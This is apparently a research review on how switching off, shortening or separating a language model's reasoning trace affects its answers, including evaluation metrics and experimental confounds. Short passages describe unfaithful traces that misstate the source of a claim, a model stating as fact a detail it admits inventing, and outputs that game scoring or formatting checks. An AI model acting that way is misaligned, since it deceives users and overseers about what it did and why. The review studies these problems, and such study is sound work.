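# How Suppressing or Separating a Language Model's Reasoning Affects the Quality and Faithfulness of Its Answers

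## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to suppress or separate it?

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers may work through Euclid's algorithm before it replies. Most of the leading commercial models now write traces by default, because traces help a great deal with mathematics, code and other problems that take several steps. Researchers have found that traces make some kinds of long prose worse, which raises the question of what happens to an answer when someone switches the trace off, shortens it, replaces it, or moves it into a separate step.

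### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is a product (the vertical bar reads "given"):

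p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier words. If the model writes a wrong date in its second sentence, that date is part of the text it uses to write the third.

A trace works through the same dependence. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, describe thinking mode as two draws, one after the other. With r for the trace:

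first draw r from p(r | x), then draw y from p(y | x, r)

In non-thinking mode the model skips the first draw and takes y straight from p(y | x). Since r is itself a random draw, the same prompt gives different traces on different runs, and the overall chance of an answer in thinking mode is an average over all of them:

p(y | x, thinking on) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), summed over every possible trace r

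So a trace can help on average and still spoil a particular answer.

Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that a reasoning trace consists of the same ordinary tokens as the answer. Special markers show where the trace starts and stops, and a program uses them to keep the trace out of the answer shown to the reader. The model learns in training to put its scratch work between the markers, but it can fail to do so.

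The oldest way to get a model to write a reasoning trace is to ask for one. In 2022, Wei et al. and Kojima et al. got models to write out solution steps before a final answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. These steps are part of the visible reply.

A reasoning model writes a long trace before every answer without being asked, because its developers have trained it to. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early reasoning models. The answer after the trace may well contain a second, tidier set of steps.

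Many newer models can answer either with or without a trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team built both modes into a family of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on which much of the research relies. The team took a model that already wrote traces and trained it further on a mixture of examples with and without them. The examples without a trace kept the markers but had nothing between them, so the model learned to answer immediately after an empty pair. Only the flagship models were trained on this mixture; according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller ones learned both modes from the flagships. The Qwen team also noticed that a model with both modes could answer from a half-finished trace, which makes it possible to cap the length of the reasoning.

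Such a model is especially useful for research because researchers can run the same weights (the numbers set by training) with the trace on and off, so that only the trace differs. Models with similar names do not always allow this. The comparison in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, but leaves out OLMo 3.1, whose Think and Instruct versions have separate weights.

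### Suppressing the trace

Suppression here means any method that removes, forbids or shortens the trace. The main ones are:

- A mode switch is a setting in the software that turns thinking on or off.
- An empty trace puts the opening and closing markers into the text with nothing between them, so that the model draws y from p(y | x, r = empty). *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) uses a variant with a single dummy sentence, which declares the thinking finished.
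- An instruction asks the model in plain words not to reason. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, use a soft version that permits a short lead-in without explanation, and a strict one: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
- A prefilled answer starts the reply on the model's behalf. Lei and colleagues supply the words "The answer is" and an open box, and the model has to carry on from there.
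- Lower reasoning effort keeps the trace but usually shortens it. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level.
- A cut-off stops the trace after a fixed number of tokens and inserts the closing marker. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) does this at several points between 128 and 2,048 tokens.
- Training can teach a model to do without. Kim and colleagues train a small second network that looks at the question and adjusts a few of the model's parameters, with the aim of getting thinking-mode answers and no trace.

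On Qwen3, the mode switch works by inserting an empty trace, so the first two methods are identical. This isn't true of every model. In *S1Arena-MM*, an empty trace and "thinking off" give identical prompts for the Qwen3.5 models, but the empty-trace prompt for Qwen3.8-27B also has a line that sets its reasoning effort, and the one for Gemma 4 has a flag that announces thinking. These models answered somewhat less accurately with the empty trace than with thinking off. Readers of a study that "disabled reasoning" should therefore check which method it used.

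Most ways of suppressing reasoning are unavailable on the newest commercial models. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error when a developer tries to disable thinking, while Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets developers disable it at high effort or below. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the effort level "none", and Google provides no way to turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also rules out prefilled answers and warns that telling the model to answer directly does not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. The remaining option on Fable 5.2 is to lower the effort. These restrictions are one reason the cleanest experiments tend to use open-weight or older models.

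### Separating the trace from the answer

Decoupling keeps the reasoning but takes it out of the single stream in which trace and answer normally follow each other. It also comes in several forms:

- A second model writes the trace. Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026), in *Think Before you Write*, have one model turn a book into questions and answers about a character, and place these between the think markers of another model, which writes the character description.
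- A second pass uses the same model twice. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, let a model reason first, and then feed the trace, finished or not, to the same model in non-thinking mode for the answer.
- Separate token budgets give the trace and the answer a limit each.
- A filtered trace passes on only part of the reasoning, or a rewritten version of it.

The formula covers all of these cases with small changes. When a second model produces the reasoning, r comes from another distribution q(r | x), and the writer still draws y from p(y | x, r). When a filter f changes the reasoning, the writer draws y from p(y | x, f(r)).

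Separate budgets keep a long trace from using up the tokens needed for the answer. Normally the trace and the answer share one cap on output, so the length of r plus the length of y must stay below a limit b. OpenAI warns developers that a request can hit the limit before any visible text appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. A model that runs out of tokens gives a bad answer or none, even if its reasoning was fine until then. Nie and colleagues therefore set one limit for the reasoning pass and another for the answer pass.

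Hiding a trace from the user neither suppresses nor decouples it. Anthropic shows users either a summary of the trace, written by a different model, or nothing. The full trace travels with the conversation in encrypted form, and the server restores it when the conversation continues. OpenAI's hidden reasoning tokens still take up space in the context window (the stretch of text that the model can condition on) and are still billed. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary is optional, but an encrypted record of the reasoning is always present. In all these products the model draws its answer from p(y | x, r), so turning off the display does not change the kind of answer the user gets. Outsiders who study the "reasoning" of a closed model are therefore often reading a paraphrase of r, while the answer depended on r itself.

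An answer without a trace before it can still contain reasoning, because the model may put the steps in the answer itself. Lei and colleagues found that this often happens.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two largely unrelated properties. Source faithfulness, or grounding, is the degree to which the document given to the model supports the claims in the answer. Trace faithfulness is the degree to which the written trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

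In an invented example, a user gives a model a chapter of a novel, remarks that the doctor must be Anna's brother, and asks for a description of the doctor. The user happens to be right, since Anna calls the doctor her brother on the last page. The trace cites that page, and the answer describes the doctor as Anna's brother, so the answer is faithful to the source. Someone then deletes the last page and runs the model again. If the model still writes "brother", now citing a passage that doesn't settle the question, the user's remark seems to have led to the claim in both runs. In that case, the first trace gave a false account of where the claim came from, even though the chapter fully supported the claim.

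The reverse can also happen, when a model admits in its trace that it is making up a detail but presents that detail as fact in its answer. For example, it might write in its trace that the chapter doesn't give the doctor's age and that forty sounds about right, then say in its answer that the doctor is forty.

Most work on writing from documents uses only the first sense of faithfulness. Papoudakis and colleagues apply it even to traces, calling a trace faithful when its questions and answers agree with a human-written description of the character. This agreement is useful to measure, but it does not show whether the writing model used the trace.

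### How to score a long answer

A mathematics problem has one right result that a program can check, but a two-page biography may contain sixty statements, some true and some false, along with opinions that are neither. The usual way to check such a text is to split it into atomic claims, which are short statements that can be checked separately.

VeriScore is a widely used version of this. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, have a language model go through the answer sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences for context so that it can work out whom "she" refers to. The model extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state, and passes over advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a language model decides whether up to ten search results support it. Factual precision is the share that passes:

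precision = supported claims / all claims

Song and colleagues class a claim as "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When human annotators checked 320 claims from model-written answers against search results, they found support for 55 percent and a contradiction for under 3 percent. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, either because the claim was too vague or because the results did not cover some part of it. A low score can therefore result from an obscure subject as well as from made-up claims.

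Precision also ignores how many supported claims an answer contains, which matters a lot when comparing long and short answers. Suppose one answer makes 50 claims and the search supports 40 of them, while another makes 10 claims and the search supports 9. The second answer has higher precision, 90 percent against 80, but gives the reader far fewer supported claims. The first also contains 10 unsupported claims against the second's 1, so which is better depends on what the reader wants. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer containing only one fact, which is correct, gets the same perfect score as an answer with fifty correct facts and is far easier to produce. They therefore also report the detail level, which they define as the number of correct facts. Length in words would be a poor substitute, since a model can lengthen an answer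 by making things up.

VeriScore tries to fold both concerns into one number. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 30, the long answer has a recall of 1 and scores 0.89, while the short one has a recall of 9/30 and scores 0.45. With K = 10, the long answer still scores 0.89, but the short one scores 0.90. The ranking can therefore depend on K, which researchers set in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the models' answers in a domain, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Both methods make K depend on which models are included, so F1 scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Precision and detail level,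 reported separately, are easier to interpret than F1.

Precision and detail level don't measure relevance. During training, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model answer a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was close to useless, but it scored high on both measures.

When the model writes from a document, the evidence should come from that document, not the web. Researchers check this by testing entailment, which means whether a passage supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models for this task, the best of which matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost. Papoudakis and colleagues use a later, larger version. They split each book into chunks of 1,024 tokens, score every claim against every chunk, and count a claim as grounded if its highest score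 exceeds 0.5. This seems reasonable for "he is a doctor" but less so for "he grows more bitter with age", where the evidence may be spread across ten chapters and no single chunk is enough.

Other metrics compare the answer with a reference text written by a human. One is PRISMA, which Mahon and Lapata (2024) introduced for plot summaries in *A Modular Approach for Multimodal Summarization of TV Shows*. It is the harmonic mean of fact-precision, the share of the answer's facts that the reference supports, and fact-recall, the share of the reference's facts that the answer supports. By design, a true fact that the reference leaves out counts as an error, since Mahon and Lapata treat it as irrelevant. This rule is strict when references are short. In BookWorm, the main dataset of Papoudakis and colleagues, references average 89 words, and an answer that adds ten true details from the novel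 can lose points for all ten. PRISMA measures agreement with what one person chose to mention, so a low score is weak evidence that the model invented facts.

Papoudakis and colleagues add two checks against the reference. They test whether the answer contains the information needed to answer questions about the reference, and they count the people, places and other entities that appear in both texts.

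ROUGE is older and cruder, and measures only shared words. The common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps between them. Against the reference "the doctor is her brother", the answer "the doctor is not her brother" contains all five reference words in order, so it scores about 0.91 out of 1 despite meaning the opposite. ROUGE measures how closely an answer resembles the reference in wording and length, but barely measures whether the answer is true.

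Finally, a language model can act as the judge, scoring an answer, picking the better of two, or ranking several. This is often the only affordable way to assess style, organisation or helpfulness, but it is unreliable on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) compared model judges with human experts on outputs that averaged over 9,000 tokens. Without a scoring guide or a reference answer, GLM-5.1 agreed with the experts on about 61 percent of decisions, and GPT-4o-mini on 39 percent.

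Judges also have biases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test across several languages, they favoured whichever answer came first, on every criterion. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69 percent of the time. This preference for length varied between models, and a couple of small ones favoured long answers slightly less than people do. A length bias complicates tests of traces, because an answer written after a trace may be longer or shorter than one written without. Chen, Dong and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which corrects for order but not for length.

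## How can an experiment isolate the effect of the trace?

An ideal experiment would change only the reasoning trace and keep the weights, the prompt, the space allowed for the answer and the scoring the same. Any difference in the answer would then have to come from the trace. No design in use fully achieves this, and some fall far short.

### Comparing two models

The weakest design compares a reasoning model with a related model that answers directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the models also differ in their weights, and usually in their training data and release date, the comparison can help a buyer choose between them but can't isolate the effect of the trace.

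Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that comparing reasoning models with separate chat models can be badly misleading. They had models hold emotional-support conversations and scored them from 1 to 10 on whether they held back advice that the user didn't want. Three reasoning models scored about two points below their chat counterparts (o3 was 2.21 below GPT-5.4, for example), so reasoning seemed to hurt. Huang and colleagues then turned reasoning on and off within each of 11 models. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 0.17 points (95 percent interval −0.17 to +0.57). No model got significantly worse and three got significantly better, so they retracted their earlier claim that reasoning hurt. Each model faced only about 25 scenarios, too few to rule out a small effect, but a general two-point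 drop would have been hard to miss.

A better baseline helps a little. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output with instruction-tuned relatives rather than raw pretrained models, which would also be worse at following requests for reasons unrelated to the trace. Even so, the two models in each pair learned from different examples, which could also affect their answers.

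### Switching the trace on and off

A same-weights comparison removes differences in training, so it can show how turning on the trace changes one model's answers. It can also show that the trace is not the cause of a problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, four models treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off, so the weakness must have another cause.

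Reasoning cannot always be turned off completely in commercial models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with thinking on and off, but the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, so for that model the comparison is between minimal and low thinking. Models from different providers also used different numbers of tokens when thinking was on, so a difference between their results could be due to how much they reasoned.

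The amount of reasoning also depends on the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B's average trace on a set of mathematics problems fell from 8,003 tokens to 3,762 when the problems came with a long input. Its answers in non-thinking mode shrank by only 19 percent. A model writing about a whole novel in its prompt may therefore reason much less than it would about a short question, even in thinking mode.

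### Varying the amount

An on/off test measures only two amounts of thinking, and the effect can change direction between them. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models understand the word "some". A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. Kou and colleagues gave such sentences to Qwen3-8B with thinking off, with thinking stopped at various lengths, and with enough room for the model to stop by itself.

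With 128 tokens of thinking, the model drew the everyday inference 37.2 points more often than with thinking off. It did so 5.1 points more often at 512 tokens, but 21.8 points less often at 1,024 and 28.2 points less often when it stopped by itself. A researcher who tested only 128 tokens would therefore have reported the opposite effect from one who let the model finish.

Effort settings are a convenient way to vary the amount of reasoning, but they don't fix where it stops. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) compared effort settings on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The researchers stopped all runs at 512 tokens and forced an answer from any that were unfinished. Low and medium effort were 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate than high effort under this limit. Most of this lead came from questions on which the lower setting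 had finished and the higher one hadn't. Where neither had finished, the differences were small and went both ways, and high effort could be more accurate if it was allowed to finish. The lead therefore mostly reflects earlier stopping rather than better reasoning.

Stopping sooner doesn't always explain the whole effect, though. Carlon and colleagues also asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early. At 512 tokens, this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 3.8 points overall and by 2.7 points on the runs that were unfinished both with and without the instruction.

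Stating a token limit in the prompt controlled the trace's length much less well. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. A study therefore needs to report how many tokens the model actually used, whatever the setting.

### Editing the trace

Researchers get the most control when they choose the trace themselves. They can cut the trace short, scramble it, or replace it with another one. In the notation of the first section, they set r and observe how p(y | x, r) changes.

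In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models write full traces for multiple-choice questions. They then gave each model the first 10 percent of its trace, then the first 20 percent, and so on, each time closing the trace and measuring the probability of every answer letter. Accuracy was 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points higher with the full trace than with no trace.

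That gain could in principle come from the extra text alone, whatever it says, so Ballon and colleagues repeated the test with three substitutes of the same length:

- Random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points. Length alone did very little.
- A trace from another question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. Text that merely looks like reasoning didn't help, and sometimes it did serious damage.
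- The trace's own tokens in random order changed it by +0.3 to +10.8 points. Some of the benefit came from having the right words in view, but most of it needed them in order.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on the trace's content. However, it comes from questions with single-letter answers, and the model would never write a scrambled trace by itself. The method would be harder to apply to a two-page biography, where there is no single probability to measure.

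### Giving the writer someone else's reasoning

An experiment can keep the writer's weights fixed and have a separate model supply the trace, as in the character-description study by Papoudakis and colleagues. This design can show whether one trace helps the writer more than another. But an improvement could arise because the second model encodes more relevant information, processed the source more thoroughly, or used a more helpful format. To attribute the improvement to the separation itself, a researcher would also have to test the writer with a trace it generated itself, in the same format and with the same access to the source.

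The result also depends on whether the writer can add its own reasoning. Ballon and colleagues gave a second, usually stronger, model partial traces that had led the first model to a wrong answer. With the first fifth of the trace, the second model got 21 to 34 percent of these GPQA Diamond questions right when it had to answer immediately, and 43 to 68 percent when it could continue reasoning first. A study that leaves the writer's thinking mode on therefore measures the combined effect of the borrowed trace and the writer's own reasoning.

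### Training with and without traces

Another approach is to train two copies of a model on the same examples, one with traces and one with answers only. This tests whether learning to write traces is worthwhile, but because it also changes the weights, it can't isolate the effect of a trace as the model writes it.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) applies this design to questions whose source documents contradict each other. With a minimal prompt, the copy trained on answers alone did worse on every measure than the copy also trained on traces. But the traces also included a verdict on each document and the type of conflict between them, which the answer-only copy never saw. The gain might therefore come from those labels and not from the reasoning. The paper proposes the right control, which is to teach the same labels without arranging them as a trace, but that experiment had not yet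 been run.

The training examples in an answer-only copy can contain an empty trace or no think markers at all. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tests how this choice affects a model's tendency to reason.

Scores alone can also mislead. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), training without reasoning raised one small model's score on an instruction-following test to 45.37 percent. But when the researchers read the model's outputs, they found meaningless fragments that satisfied the formatting rules and ignored the rest of the request.

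### When the trace and the answer share a token limit

A long trace can leave no room for the answer, and this confound is large enough to mask all the effects above. Nie and colleagues call the resulting loss the coupling tax.

Nie and colleagues first tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model solved 87.5 percent of them in non-thinking mode and 18.0 percent in thinking mode, where 98.6 percent of responses reached the limit. Nie and colleagues describe these responses as giving no parseable answer. That is a little too strong, because their scoring program fell back on the last number in the text, which was correct in about 17 percent of them. At 512 tokens, thinking mode scored 56.9 percent with this fallback and would have scored under 6 percent without it.

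A simple formula shows where the loss comes from. Let F(b) be the share of responses that finish within a limit of b tokens, α_c the accuracy of those that finish, and α_t the accuracy of those that don't:

accuracy(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

At 512 tokens, 37.4 percent of the thinking responses finished. Of these, 99.0 percent were correct, compared with 31.8 percent of the rest. The observed accuracy is the weighted average of these two rates, 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, as it would be for any model. The 99.0 percent does not measure how accurate thinking mode is in general, because easy problems need short traces and so finish first.

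Thinking mode catches up when the token limit is higher. On GSM8K, it matched non-thinking mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens, though it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 for non-thinking mode. The other two tests were MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and five BIG-Bench Hard tasks on topics such as dates and logical deduction.

| Test (Qwen3-8B) | Token limit | Non-thinking | Thinking |
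|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

The crossover came between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on BIG-Bench Hard and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. An experiment with the same model and problems can therefore find that thinking helps or that it doesn't, depending on the token limit.

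Larger models lost more accuracy in thinking mode because they wrote longer traces. With a 512-token limit, Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.5 percent of GSM8K problems in non-thinking mode and 18.4 percent in thinking mode, where only 0.7 percent of its responses finished. The scores alone could be misread as evidence that reasoning does more harm to stronger models.

To see whether the unfinished traces contained anything useful, Nie and colleagues compared two procedures. Both start with a quick non-thinking attempt and send a problem to thinking mode only if that attempt reaches its length limit. The first procedure, TOWN, uses one length limit for the trace and the answer together. The second, IRIS, sends an unfinished trace to a separate non-thinking pass with its own limit.

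On MATH-500, with 2,048 tokens for thinking, IRIS scored 67.2 percent and TOWN scored 55.0. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, more traces finished and the gap shrank, with IRIS at 74.0 percent and TOWN at 71.8. Qwen3.5-27B still often ran out of tokens at the 4,096 limit, and with that model IRIS scored 79.5 percent and TOWN 45.0, averaged over three runs of 200 problems.

The most informative comparison covers 64 problems on which Qwen3-8B had reached the 4,096-token limit without finishing. Accuracy was 68.8 percent with the separate pass and 37.5 percent with the shared limit. Both procedures used the same traces, so the difference came from how the answer was collected. A low score under a shared limit therefore does not measure how good the reasoning was.

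However, a truncated trace can itself lower accuracy. In another test on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues stopped the trace after 256 tokens and gave a separate pass another 256 for the answer. Accuracy rose to 67.6 percent, but the model did much better with no trace, at 87.0 percent. So lack of room for the answer explains only part of the loss at very low limits. The rest comes from cutting the trace short, and we still can't infer from it how a finished trace would affect accuracy.

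A token limit probably affects long answers more than answers to maths problems. A final number takes a few tokens, while a two-page biography may take a thousand or more. A limit that leaves ample room for the number could cut the biography off halfway. The scorer would then record less detail and might attribute the loss to the reasoning rather than the limit.

Truncation can also contribute to a loss without being its main cause. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, 164 Python problems with a limit of 512 tokens. Adding a comment that told it to think step by step cut its success rate from 64.6 to 49.4 percent. Average output grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of responses cut off before completing any code rose from 1.2 to 9.1 percent. None of those responses passed. But the success rate also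 fell among the responses that fit within the limit, from 66.7 to 52.3 percent. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation accounts for about a third of the loss.

The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. In the small model's base version, which had no instruction tuning, the same comment raised the success rate from 9.8 to 23.2 percent. It would be rash to assume the result applies to today's large models.

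### Noise, averages, length and wording

Two runs of the same test can differ by chance. Kou and colleagues ran every condition with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) and reported intervals for the differences. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the variation. Nie and colleagues used it and still got 69.5 percent in one run and 60.0 percent in another on the same 200 MATH-500 problems, with the same mode and limit.

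They blame tiny rounding differences between machines. But the first run was right on 24 of the 29 problems where the two disagreed, which looks too lopsided for random rounding, so something else in the set-up may have changed. Either way, a gap of five points between two separately run conditions is weak evidence that the conditions caused it.

Comparing the same items one by one across both conditions helps isolate the effect of the trace. For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test ignores the items that came out the same in both conditions and checks whether the others split unevenly. In one of Nie and colleagues' comparisons on MATH-500, an improved version of IRIS scored 6.4 points higher than its shared-limit counterpart. It solved 63 problems that the counterpart missed, and missed 31 that the counterpart solved.

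An average does not show those 31. In the trace-cutting experiment, Ballon and colleagues found that models answered 7 to 11 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without a trace but incorrectly with the full one, even though every model's accuracy rose overall. If a trace corrected a tenth of the answers and spoiled another tenth, its average effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the trace does nothing.

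Answer length is harder to control for, because the trace may change it. Suppose that thinking mode produces shorter biographies with fewer errors. Comparing only biographies of equal length would show whether the trace improves accuracy other than by shortening the output. Comparing all the biographies, regardless of length, would show the difference a user would see. Both comparisons are useful, but researchers should specify which one they made.

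The wording around the trace can matter as much as the trace. Kou and colleagues found that thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 draw the "not all" inference 21.2 points more often when they asked yes/no questions, but 5.1 points less often when they offered three choices. Their usual phrase for stopping Qwen3-8B early mentions limited time, so they also tested a bare closing marker. The effect at 1,024 tokens was similar, at −21.8 points with the phrase and −24.4 with the marker.

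Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became less accurate when they gave it the last tenth of its own trace. In 27 percent of its traces, the model had written the command that puts a box around a final answer, which made the model more likely to output the letter A next. They noticed this only because they had checked accuracy at every step.

### A checklist

The first three questions below decide whether a result is about the trace at all. The others bear on how far to trust it.

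- Did the same weights produce both sets of answers?
- What did "off" mean in practice, and how many tokens of reasoning did the model use in each condition?
- Did the answers have room to finish? The study should give the answer its own limit, or report how many responses ran out of space.
- Did the researchers use several seeds and give an interval for the difference on the same items?
- How many items got better, and how many got worse?
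- Did the answers change in length, and does the study report precision and detail level separately?
- If the researchers edited or replaced the trace, did they also try irrelevant text of the same length?
- Does the effect survive a second prompt or answer format, and did anyone read the outputs?

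## Does switching the trace off stop the model from reasoning?

Switching the trace off usually doesn't stop a model from reasoning, at least on problems that take several steps. The model often puts its working into the answer instead. Even a model that answers in a single word does some computation first, and newer models can do more of it than older ones. A comparison between "on" and "off" therefore depends on how much working the "off" answers contain.

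### What models write with thinking off

Lei and colleagues tested this on six models: Qwen3 with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used two sets each of yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and maths problems without answer options (GSM8K and MATH). The six modes were thinking on, thinking off, and thinking off with one of four additions: "Think step by step", the soft instruction not to explain, the strict one, or the prefilled answer.

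GPT-5.5 was then used to classify whether the text before the final answer contained at least one reasoning step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five human annotators labelled 600 of the outputs, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's on 98.8 percent. The table gives the share of outputs with visible reasoning.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
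|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Maths, no options | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The two smaller Qwen models produced about three-quarters of these outputs, so the exact rates depend heavily on them. But with thinking off, the order of the three rows was the same in all six models. Adding "Think step by step" brought back much of the visible reasoning, even on yes/no questions, though GPT-5.4 still mostly gave only the answer when it had options to choose from.

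A response counts as containing reasoning even if it has just one short step, so the table doesn't show how much reasoning moved into the answer. The amount is probably much less than a trace would contain, because non-thinking responses in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs were about a fifth as long as thinking ones.

With thinking switched off, whether a model still writes out its reasoning depends on the question's form and subject as well as its difficulty. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, along with rewritten versions of them, keeping thinking off. The model reasoned visibly on 87 percent of the originals, 90 percent of the versions that required it to produce the number itself, and 37 percent of the versions that proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the same model wrote out reasoning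 for 4 percent of humanities questions and 60 percent of science and maths questions.

### What it costs to remove the written steps

Across the five models that can turn thinking off completely, the strict instruction lowered accuracy on the maths problems by about 15 points on average, but no single model had a change close to that average. In the table below, "bare answers" are responses containing only the answer, and the changes compare the strict instruction with turning thinking off without it.

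| Model | GSM8K: bare answers | GSM8K: accuracy change | MATH: bare answers | MATH: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Two of the Qwen models kept writing out their working despite being told not to, and their performance barely dropped, while the models that complied did much worse. I think this is fairly strong evidence that the written steps helped the models perform well, and that a study reporting "no loss without reasoning" may have tested a model that was still writing out its reasoning.

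One MATH problem shows how the loss can happen. The task was to find the smallest value that satisfied a condition, and the correct answer was −9. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B wrote 61 words of working and got it right, but under the strict instruction it answered 9.

The soft instruction, which permits a short lead-in, sometimes lowered accuracy more than the strict one. Qwen3-32B scored 72.3 percent on MATH with thinking off, 66.1 percent with the strict instruction and 36.9 percent with the soft one. The text it wrote before its answer was much less relevant to the question under the soft instruction, so the model had apparently skipped its working more often, even though the wording was less strict.

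Prefilling the answer lowered accuracy more than any other mode, though Lei and colleagues could test it only on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek. Compared with thinking off, average accuracy fell from 83.9 to 74.7 percent on yes/no questions, from 77.7 to 59.9 on multiple choice, and from 83.8 to 32.8 on maths. Part of the drop was due to formatting, since DeepSeek left nearly a third of its answer boxes empty, unclosed or unreadable, and these counted as wrong. Two of the models also ran on a different set-up from the one they used with thinking off.

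Prefilling did not reliably stop the reasoning either. On the maths problems, Qwen3-4B went on to reason after filling in the box in 98.9 percent of its responses, too late to affect the boxed answer, which was correct on only 18.6 percent of the problems. Qwen3-235B said that a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, then compared the two sizes and corrected itself to "no". Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer.

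The yes/no questions are a cleaner test of the effect of thinking, because Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to nearly all of them with thinking off. On StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts, its accuracy was 81.5 percent with thinking on and 71.3 percent with it off. The prompt "Think step by step" recovered some of the difference, raising accuracy to 75.7 percent. On BoolQ, the easier set, thinking made almost no difference (89.2 percent on, 89.4 percent off). The maths scores are less useful because Lei and colleagues capped the two smaller Qwen models at 4,096 tokens with thinking on, which probably cut off many traces.

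### When training rewards an empty trace

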